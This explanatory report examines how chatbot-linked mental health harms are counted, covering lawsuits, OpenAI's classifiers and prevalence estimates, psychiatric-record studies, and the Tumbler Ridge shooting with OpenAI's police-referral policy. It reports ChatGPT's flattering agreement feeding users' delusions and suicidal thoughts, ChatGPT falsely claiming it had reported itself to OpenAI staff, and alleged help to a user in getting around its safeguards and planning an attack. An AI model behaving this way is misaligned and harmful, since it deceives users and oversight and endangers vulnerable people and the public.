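OpenAI answered the Raines' suit on 25 November 2025. The company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said Adam had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It accused the parents of quoting selectively.

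As with delusions, many cases would occur by coincidence alone. At the World Health Organization's estimate of about nine suicides a year per 100,000 people, some 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. A few dozen lawsuits can't show whether ChatGPT has raised that number.

A court has to answer a narrower question, roughly whether the product was a substantial factor in one particular death. Earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle that in OpenAI's favour, since a bad reply could do the most harm to someone already at risk. The 100 referrals are evidence for the company, but ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and also encouraged him, as his parents allege. To judge between the two accounts, one would need to read the whole conversation from start to finish and see whether his plans came before the chatbot's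 replies or grew out of them. Even then, experts might disagree, as two clinicians did about Brooks.

OpenAI has also argued that users who were harmed were breaking its terms of service, according to the Pulitzer Center. That might reduce its liability, but it has less to do with what happened, since a teenager who breaks the rules can still be harmed.

The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, whereas other claims require proof of carelessness. The families reply that features such as emotional intimacy are design choices and therefore possible defects. If OpenAI wins this argument, a judge could dismiss many of the claims without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to a death. Anyone counting incidents from court records should not treat a dismissal as proof that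 the chatbot was harmless or a settlement as proof that it was to blame.

### Cases that never reach a court

Deaths are heavily overrepresented in these lawsuits. Five of the eight cases in the November 2025 petition involved a death, compared with three of the nearly 50 crises that the Times counted. American lawyers usually take such cases for a share of the award, and sixty depositions are expensive, so a man who lost his job and spent a month in hospital may have a good claim that isn't worth bringing.

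Coordinated lawsuits weaken this filter somewhat, because plaintiffs can share the cost of evidence. Tech Justice Law (2026), Meetali Jain's organisation, announced three new suits in October, only one of them over a death. The claims have also spread beyond suicide and delusion. Bowen Wan's parents accuse OpenAI of effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

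The family also needs access to the device. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Lebanese security forces began examining his devices, and his family spent three months without information. His father, Charbel, eventually reached Jain, who filed a suit in San Francisco in October. Charbel alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. He told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions, a detail he could only have got from the logs.

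Habib's case shows that a family abroad can use an American court. A Canadian mother did the same in June, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. But his is the first case from the Middle East among the 33, and it was probably not the first such death there. A parent in Lebanon or Indonesia has to suspect the chatbot, recover the messages, and then find a lawyer in California. Families also have less reason to sue the maker of a small companion app, which may have no money to pay damages, even if its product is more dangerous.

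Arbitration keeps other cases out of public view. Many companies' terms of service require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and arbitration usually produces no public complaint, hearing or judgment. A mother from Texas told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to push her family's case into arbitration, relying on terms that her son had accepted at 15. The public knows of her case because she had already sued. If a family accepts arbitration from the start, there may be no public record for reporters or incident databases to draw on.

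State governments can get around some of these obstacles because they don't need a grieving family as a client and can sue over false safety claims without proving what killed a particular person. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits that eight attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The attorneys general mainly allege that the company told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. However, the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one investigation than to eight.

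### How lawyers and reporters supply each other

The same cases keep appearing in both the press and the courts. Brooks, Irwin and Ceccanti's wife all talked to reporters before they sued, and the Journal covered the Soelberg case before either estate went to court.

Lawyers and families also bring cases to reporters. The Journal and CNN were first to report the November 2025 suits, according to Dupré, and the Times had a long story ready on the day the Raines sued. Such reporting takes more than an afternoon, so the lawyers or the families must have talked to the reporters in advance. Tech Justice Law's web page on the Shamblin case links to coverage by CNN, The Guardian, the Times and Futurism, where other families looking for help may find it. By November 2025, the two firms behind the seven suits were looking into "dozens of other potential claimants".

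This arrangement is not improper, since lawyers need clients and reporters need documents, and without it most of these deaths would have remained private. But a newspaper story and a lawsuit about the same person are not independent confirmation, because both often rely on the same relative's account and data from the same phone. The arrangement also favours cases that resemble earlier ones, because a lawyer who has already built an argument about GPT-4o's flattery will look for more clients whose cases fit it.

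The legal process can even change how a case is described. To have the eight suits handled together, the lawyers had to persuade a judge that the suits were alike. Their petition lists "AI-related delusional disorder" among the harms in every one, including Adam Raine's, although his parents' public complaint was mainly that ChatGPT had become his confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A researcher who classified the cases from this petition would count eight cases of delusion. The petition also gives Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another.

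Databases can then present the allegations as facts. The OECD's incident monitor lists the November suits under the title *Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Encouraged Suicides, Leading to Harm and Legal Action*, which correctly refers to allegations. But the entry's AI-generated explanation states that the use of the chatbots "has directly led to significant harm", which the families still have to prove.

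## Counting from company logs and hospital records

Even a complete list of lawsuits and news stories wouldn't show how many other people had similar conversations. OpenAI held the conversations and could have found out, but until 2025 its investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation material, not for users in distress.

Some OpenAI staff had seen the risk long before. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Replika was using OpenAI's technology for an app that lets people create AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and sometimes got disturbing guidance, according to the investigation in Khaleej Times. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together.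 Krueger later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages. This is consistent with the finding that the company wasn't searching for self-harm, because software can label every message as it arrives without anyone using the labels to find users in trouble.

### The tools OpenAI already had

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in autumn 2024, after testers of a new voice mode had told the chatbot that they would miss it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, published the results jointly with the MIT Media Lab. They had built 25 *classifiers*. Each one instructs a language model to read a conversation, or part of one, and answer a single question about it, such as whether the chatbot called the user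 by a pet name. The classifiers work in two stages:

1. Five broad classifiers check the conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence.
2. If one of these finds something, the program runs the narrower classifiers linked to it, which look for particular signs such as a user seeking support. Otherwise it skips them, so it spends little time on conversations about spreadsheets.

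The team ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, and nobody read the conversations. The program kept only the labels, tied to an internal user number so the researchers could follow the same person over several months. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users examined hardly ever triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warned that effects on such a small group might not show up in platform-wide averages.

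The classifiers seem to have measured something real, because people who considered ChatGPT a friend also triggered them more often. But the study covered only English conversations in voice mode, and the team checked each classifier against a small set of examples. None of the five broad classifiers looked for delusions or suicidal plans. Still, OpenAI could already scan millions of conversations for psychological signs before Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi in May 2025.

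Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran some of the company's published classifiers on Brooks's conversation. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness", according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Adler complained that OpenAI had tools that could detect this but had left the signal "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", as Nolan (2025) reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

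ChatGPT had told Brooks that it was reporting itself and that OpenAI's staff would review the conversation as a "high-severity incident", but it had no way to report itself. The claim was so convincing that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether it had added the feature. OpenAI confirmed that it hadn't. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI several times, and the replies included advice on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

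Adler's test detected the signs in one conversation already known to be delusional, but it doesn't show how many harmless conversations would have scored as high. ChatGPT was flattering many people that spring, so a scan for agreement alone might have flagged millions. But Brooks had also spent about 300 hours on the conversation, most of them within three weeks, and OpenAI's own study had shown that the company could identify its heaviest users. A scan for both agreement and heavy use would probably have produced a list short enough for people to check.

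### What OpenAI disclosed in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gave the company's first estimates of the percentage of users in distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages convert into numbers of people as follows.

| Signs found | Share of users in a week | Number of people | Share of messages |
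|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people showed more than one kind of sign, so adding the rows would count them twice. The total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people a week.

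To get these figures, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to what such conversations look like and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions. After the release of GPT-5 in August, the safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations. OpenAI didn't give the size of the sample or say how often its detection system was wrong, but it acknowledged that it had to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases.

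Because these signs are so rare, a few false alarms can greatly change the result. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that catches 24 of them and wrongly flags 46 of the other 99,970 users will report 70 in 100,000, or 0.07%. That is more than twice the true rate, even though the system wrongly flagged fewer than one in 2,000 unaffected users. If the true rate were 0.14%, a system that raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would also report 0.07%. OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve.

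The clinicians who helped OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. Judging whether a user is psychotic may well be harder, as the disagreement over Brooks suggests.

The last column of the table hints at how ill the 560,000 people were. If 0.07% of users sent worrying messages that made up 0.01% of all messages, the average flagged user sent about a seventh as many worrying messages as an ordinary user sends messages of any kind. That ratio is approximate because the percentages are heavily rounded, and a deluded person also sends messages that look normal on their own. But most of these people were probably not spending whole days in a delusion, as Brooks did, though thousands could have been.

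### Half a million people and nearly 50 cases

OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 people is more than 11,000 times the nearly 50 mental health crises the Times found, but the two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show how many crises the press missed. The Times counted crises in people's lives, some of which ended in hospital or death, while OpenAI counted people whose words suggested that they might be ill. OpenAI's estimate could include someone who told ChatGPT about hearing voices and was sensibly advised to see a doctor, or someone who would have become psychotic without ever using a chatbot.

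The two figures also cover different periods, months for the reporters' cases and a single week for OpenAI's. More people must show such signs over a year than in one week, since some recover and others fall ill, but how many more can't be calculated from a weekly share.

OpenAI's figure is closest to a measure of exposure, the number of people in a fragile state whom a bad reply could harm. Estimating how many people were harmed would also require knowing how often ChatGPT gave such people a bad reply and how often a bad reply led to harm. OpenAI said only that an update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, which could mean a drop from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 560,000 people received a single reply, the rates after the update would mean 19,600 or 1,960 bad replies a week.

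OpenAI published absolute scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the August version, which experts had already judged safer than GPT-4o. But OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to make its models fail, so neither score measures how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

The disclosure's sample also came from after GPT-5's release, so it doesn't cover the spring of 2025, when GPT-4o was the default and Brooks and Torres became deluded. Without a figure for that period, nobody can tell whether the flattering updates made such episodes more common.

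Comparisons with the general population don't settle this either. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so it would be surprising if no ChatGPT users had mentioned such thoughts. But that figure covers a whole year and includes people who had made no plans, so it doesn't show whether 0.15% in a week is high or low. Some mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Most of those people would show no sign of psychosis in a given week, but a chatbot that agreed with everything might still be bad for them.

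Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish new figures within six months to a year, to show whether its changes had worked. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but did not update the share in each group. If the October shares still held, about 630,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would fall into each of the other groups.

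ChatGPT's figures can't substitute for figures from Gemini, Claude, Meta AI or Character.AI. People who use an app to talk to invented characters probably become attached to a chatbot more often than people who want help with homework. A fair comparison would require all the companies to use the same definitions.

### What Danish psychiatrists found in their files

Psychiatric records offer a check on these figures that doesn't depend on an AI company. They can include people who never sued and never wrote to a reporter. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million inhabitants. The researchers worked in three steps:

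1. They took every patient who had been in contact with the services between September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's launch, and 12 June 2025. There were 53,974 patients, with 10.7 million notes between them.
2. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, which ChatGPT itself had suggested. This left 181 notes about 126 patients.
3. Two researchers separately judged whether each note described potentially harmful consequences of using a chatbot, and settled any doubtful cases by discussion. They ended up with 38 patients.

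Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Mania, depression, and obsessions and compulsions also appeared, each in fewer than five patients. Eating disorders and compulsions don't feature in the best-known news stories or lawsuits, so the records may have revealed a gap in news coverage. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms.

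The search ended the day before the Times published Hill's first story on the delusions, so that story can't have prompted any of the notes. But the number of notes had been rising, and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research group, thinks staff awareness explains part of the increase. The results became public only in late 2025, in a preprint titled *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*. The evidence had been in the hospital's files for at least five months without anyone compiling it.

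The 38 patients out of 53,974 also come to 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence and does not confirm OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT's users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. The hospital figure is the share of psychiatric patients for whom staff happened to record a chatbot-related problem of any kind over nearly three years.

Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg", and there are good reasons to agree. Staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Character.AI. Patients may also admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use these systems, describes this problem as missing clinical evidence. People who never saw a psychiatrist would have no file to search.

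The count could also be too high, because the notes can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, so his group was looking for something it expected to find. He didn't judge the notes himself, but the colleagues who did counted any case in which a chatbot had potentially contributed to a patient's symptoms, including delusions about chatbots.

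*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes concerned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", meaning that a chatbot had fed their delusions, and that 17 had used AI without any apparent ill effect. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had ever talked to a chatbot. Counting every patient with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI would therefore have produced more than twice as many cases as the raters identified.

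Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. This complicates the sceptics' argument that chatbots merely give people with a long-standing illness new content for their delusions. But it doesn't show that chatbots made healthy people ill. A first episode may already be developing before anyone notices, and the raters thought that AI had most often reinforced an existing condition. Most of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, which fits the theory that its flattery was to blame, but by then more people were using ChatGPT and doctors were more likely to ask about it.

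Neither hospital can turn its count into a rate, because neither knows how many of its patients use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German university clinic, notes that few estimates exist for clinical populations. In general surveys, 25% to 50% of people say they have used chatbots for their mental health.

| Source | When the signs or harm occurred | Who held evidence first | When the public learned | What changed |
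|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample | After GPT-5's release in August 2025 | OpenAI | 27 October 2025 | OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests |
| Danish records | September 2022 to June 2025 | The chatbots' makers, then hospital staff | Late 2025 | Nothing traced to this study alone |
| Vanderbilt records | December 2022 to April 2026 | The chatbots' makers, then hospital staff | June 2026 | Nothing traced to this study alone |

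Hospital records show what happened to the patient, which company logs seldom do, but they seldom include what the chatbot wrote. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The comparison could show whether the chatbot's encouragement came before or after a patient got worse, but it will leave out anyone who refuses to share their conversations.

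### The case for using telemetry

Company logs have advantages for measuring harm that no other source can match. A company can sample this week's conversations next week, and it knows exactly how many people use its product.

OpenAI could also get much better evidence about causes. An A/B test assigns users to versions at random, so if OpenAI counted signs of psychosis in each group, a difference would be strong evidence that one version was making people worse. At a base rate of 0.07%, 10,000 people in each group would be too few, because a doubling would mean only 14 cases instead of seven, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 in each group, it would mean 140 instead of 70, which chance would be unlikely to produce. Such a count in April 2025 might have led OpenAI to stop the HH update before its general release. Although OpenAI was running these tests anyway, counting signs of psychosis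 would have raised an ethical problem, since Phang and colleagues thought users should be told about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose to take part.

However, the company decides what to count, and a scan based on Meta's old rules would not have flagged romantic chats with children. OpenAI's definitions look far more reasonable, but the company says that "even small differences in how we measure them" can greatly affect figures for such rare events, and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones. If OpenAI reported next year that the share of users with signs of psychosis had halved, outsiders couldn't tell whether users were doing better or the definition had narrowed.

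The company also decides when to publish. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more willing to publish findings that make them look good and in control of the problem. The October post fits that description, since it opened by announcing a 65% to 80% fall in unsatisfactory responses. But it also gave OpenAI's critics, and the lawyers suing the company, the figure of more than a million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. Earlier that month, Psychiatric Times (2025) had accused the big technology companies of failing to monitor their chatbots' harms carefully or report them openly. OpenAI had now done some of both, but the post did not commit it to doing so again.

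An independent audit would answer many of these objections. Clinicians whom OpenAI hadn't chosen could read a random sample of conversations and compare their judgments with the software's classifications. The sample would need to include conversations the software had classified as harmless, so that the clinicians could find cases it had missed. Because the signs are so rare, they would have to read thousands of private conversations in which nothing is wrong.

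### The cost to privacy

Cox reported in September 2026 that hundreds of contractors hired by OpenAI already read and rate real ChatGPT exchanges, sometimes whole conversations. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. A person who works with the conversations told Cox that users wouldn't imagine "some contractor somewhere" was analysing them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Fortune (2025), reporting on Meta's contractors, called the practice common in the industry.

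These contractors read conversations to improve the product, partly by making ChatGPT less sycophantic. Their work weakens the argument that companies can't look for harm because conversations are private, since users have already lost some of that privacy. The public has gained no count of harms in return. But reading more conversations could also do harm. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT things she told nobody else, and people in her position might stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought somebody was watching. Some might turn to a therapist instead, but others would probably tell no one or move to an app with no safeguards.

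The effect of a scan on privacy depends on what the company does with the result. Phang and colleagues kept labels and discarded the text, which is enough for a count. The Danish researchers searched far more sensitive files without asking the patients. But they needed approval from the region's legal office, published their search terms, and withheld any figure below five so that nobody could recognise a patient. OpenAI's October post mentions no such outside approval.

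Helping a particular person requires identifying them, and mistakes then matter much more than they do for counting. In the example above, 46 of the 70 people flagged in every 100,000 were false alarms. A statistician who knows the error rate can correct for these, but somebody might still read each person's private conversation for no good reason. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that lets users name a trusted contact, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rolls Out ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature as Safety Measure* (2026). OpenAI may alert the contact if the user discusses self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. Users who name a contact have agreed to the alert in advance, unlike people who are referred to the police.

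## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: a warning the company held for eight months

In June 2025 OpenAI staff considered giving the police the identity and conversations of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. The company decided against this *police referral*. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot and killed eight people and then herself.

In the earlier deaths, the companies had stored the conversations, but there is no public evidence that any employee read them in time. In the Tumbler Ridge case, about a dozen employees had discussed the user eight months before the attack.

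### Three delays

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers looked at it. Some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

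After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users missed. The company found the account only after her name became public.

On 10 February she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then a teacher's aide and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at the local secondary school, as CP24 (2026) reported. About 25 other people were hurt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

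OpenAI happened to meet with provincial officials the day after the shooting and didn't mention the account. The following day, it asked them for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company may not have mentioned the account at the meeting because it had not yet connected it with the shooter.

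The Journal published its story on Friday 20 February. The RCMP confirmed the same day that OpenAI had been in touch since the shootings, according to AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

| Who learned of the warning | When | Time since the flag | Time from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 2025 | Days at most | About eight months before |
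| The RCMP | About 12 February 2026 | About eight months | About two days after |
| The public | 20 February 2026 | About eight months | Ten days after |

The detection delay was only ten days, compared with 137 for Adam Raine. Tumbler Ridge looks like a success by this measure because the count starts with the harm and leaves out the eight months before the attack, the only time when anyone could have used the warning.

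The public did not learn what the conversations might have contained until 24 September, when the American magazine Mother Jones published what it said were extracts. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) summarised them. The magazine reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar, on her second account, how to get around its safeguards and gave her tactical advice. Mother Jones didn't disclose its sources, and OpenAI did not answer The Canadian Press' questions about the article. OpenAI missed a warning, and if the extracts are genuine, its product also helped a user prepare for a massacre.

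Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, had questioned OpenAI about the case in February. His office said he had not known of these particular conversations until the magazine published them. The RCMP said only that every company it had asked for information had complied.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner learned from media reports that the shooter had used OpenAI's chatbot. In February, the commissioner's office asked OpenAI about its practices and the chatbot's exchanges with the shooter, but the company didn't comply. The office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the material. OpenAI is now challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

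The province has also sued OpenAI in California, as have several victims and families. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reported on 21 September that the province claims "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". This is possible, because a call would have given the police a name and some violent writing, with plenty of time to act. But nobody has shown what they would have done with that information.

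### Why OpenAI didn't call

In June 2025 OpenAI told the police about a user only if it saw "credible and imminent planning" of violence. Roughly, staff needed reason to think the user intended violence, would act soon, and was preparing rather than fantasising. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, defended this caution in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. She wrote that the company had to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users, who use its tools responsibly.

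There is also a practical reason, which is that novelists, gamers, frightened pupils and people who are just angry all write about shootings. Van Rootselaar could have passed for one of them, since she had made an online game that simulated a massacre in a shopping mall. However, Mother Jones reported that OpenAI banned her first account because she had asked about attacking a real mall. If so, the decision is harder to defend, though reviewers may still have thought she was researching a game.

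The rule's weakness was the word "imminent". Staff who saw no sign of an imminent attack were right in a narrow sense, because the attack was eight months away. But an attacker who waits is no less dangerous, and a company that sees only text will seldom know when someone intends to act.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for referring accounts to the police "more flexible" and no longer required a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that the company would refer the June account under the new criteria.

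O'Leary didn't give a date for the change, but described it as the result of work with outside experts that had begun several months earlier. OpenAI may therefore have loosened its criteria before the attack. If it did, rechecking the accounts it had already banned for violence could have led it to alert the police to Van Rootselaar in time. O'Leary didn't mention any recheck. For future cases, she promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

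Fortune (2026) reported that Altman apologised to the town in April in a letter to its local newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities.

### How referral works now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the current process, which has four stages:

1. **Scanning.** Automated systems, including classifiers and blocklists, look for signs of violence in what users write and how they behave.
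2. **Review.** Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. **Investigation.** A small share of cases get a closer look, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
4. **Referral.** OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

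OpenAI's standard for reporting users still includes the word "imminent," but the company no longer needs to see a plan, only a risk. It still tells only the user about most bans, including those for violence.

The second stage depends on people having time to read the messages, but the small team in the Pulitzer Center story had millions to go through. One member, Sarah, used to feel that her job was reading other people's diaries.

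On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. That is a little over two a day, or about one for every 4.5 million weekly ChatGPT users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody can tell whether referrals have risen since Tumbler Ridge. The company also did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how many conversations they came from. If OpenAI's reviewers can't keep up, the total may mostly reflect how much they managed to read.

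OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government.

The Brazilian case may well have saved a child's life, but it is poor evidence about the 200 referrals. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter began. He denies guilt through his lawyer, who complains that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is reasonable because, without the replies, a reader can't tell whether "yes, do that" accepted an offer of a crisis line or approved a plan for murder.

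OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026, with anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". The company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or error rates. In the same post, it announced ChatGPT would soon give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, give teenagers less practical information about weapons, and be able to end a chat with someone who keeps returning to the idea of hurting another person.

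### Why a good classifier flags mostly innocent people

Error rates matter a great deal here, because hardly anyone who uses ChatGPT is planning a killing. The signs of psychosis that OpenAI estimated in October 2025 were rare, and planned attacks must be far rarer. An invented example shows the effect. It assumes the following:

- ChatGPT has 900 million users, and one in a million is planning serious violence in a given year.
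- The classifier catches 90% of those people. Over the year it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else.
- Human reviewers then pass on 90% of the dangerous people they see, and correctly clear 99% of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Planning violence | Innocent | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 900 | 899,999,100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 810 | About 900,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
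| Referred after human review | 729 | About 9,000 | About 1 in 13 |

The classifier is right about 99.9% of innocent users and still flags about 1,100 of them for every dangerous one. The general formula for the share of flagged people who are dangerous is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of users who are dangerous, *s* is the share of those whom the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of innocent users it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, a better catch rate hardly helps. If the classifier caught every dangerous user, more than 99.8% of the people it flagged would still be innocent. For the flags to be right half the time, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 1.1 million.

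So people have to do most of the sorting. At ten minutes a case, 900,000 flags would take 150,000 hours, or more than 80 full-time reviewers. Even then, the police would receive the names of about 9,000 innocent people a year, and the process would miss 171 of the 900 dangerous users.

A one in 13 chance that someone is planning a killing is arguably a very good tip, and a quiet police check does much less harm than a massacre. But that figure depends heavily on the assumed share of users who are planning violence. If the share were one in 100,000, nearly half the referrals would be correct. Nobody knows the true share, and OpenAI hasn't published the numbers that would help outsiders estimate it. OpenAI actually makes about 800 referrals a year, less than a tenth of the number in the example, so its reviewers may be much stricter, or its classifiers may flag far fewer people.

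The example is a strong argument against sending every automated flag to the police, but a much weaker defence of what OpenAI did in June 2025, because Van Rootselaar's account had by then been through human review and had alarmed several of the people who read it. The number of other accounts that alarmed staff as much that year and came to nothing is unknown. If there were five, the failure to call the police looks terrible, but if there were 5,000, the choice was harder than it looks in hindsight.

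### Should the law require a call?

No Canadian law specified what OpenAI had to do about a user like Van Rootselaar. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called for one national threshold at which AI companies must report people who plot or threaten violence.

Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, argues for a legal duty to report by comparing AI companies with banks and health professionals. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorism, and health professionals must report patients who seem to pose a serious threat. AI companies set their own threshold for reporting, and Giansante argues that they will tend to do nothing because they face no penalty for getting it wrong. The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a doctor has usually met the patient and isn't picking one person out of hundreds of millions. Still,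 it is odd that a bank has a stronger duty to report a suspicious transfer than OpenAI has to report a possible school shooter.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, has mixed views on a duty to report, though she is often cited as a sceptic. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she said reporting every suspicion was "just not workable", because the police couldn't handle the volume and many reports would be about harmless behaviour. But she also thought lawmakers should consider a duty, and that the police should hear about a real threat even if it isn't imminent. She worried about how the law would be drafted. A cautious law might end up close to the policy OpenAI already had, in which case it would have changed nothing in June 2025.

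Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, objects on privacy grounds. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*, he argues that a company can find dangerous users only by analysing private conversations, and he sees little difference between telling something to a chatbot and typing it into a search engine or an email. The government's previous online harms bill, which never became law, deliberately exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most harmful content. Those protections followed an outcry in 2021 over a proposal that would have made platforms monitor users and report them quickly to the police, which critics said would lead companies to report too much, to be safe.

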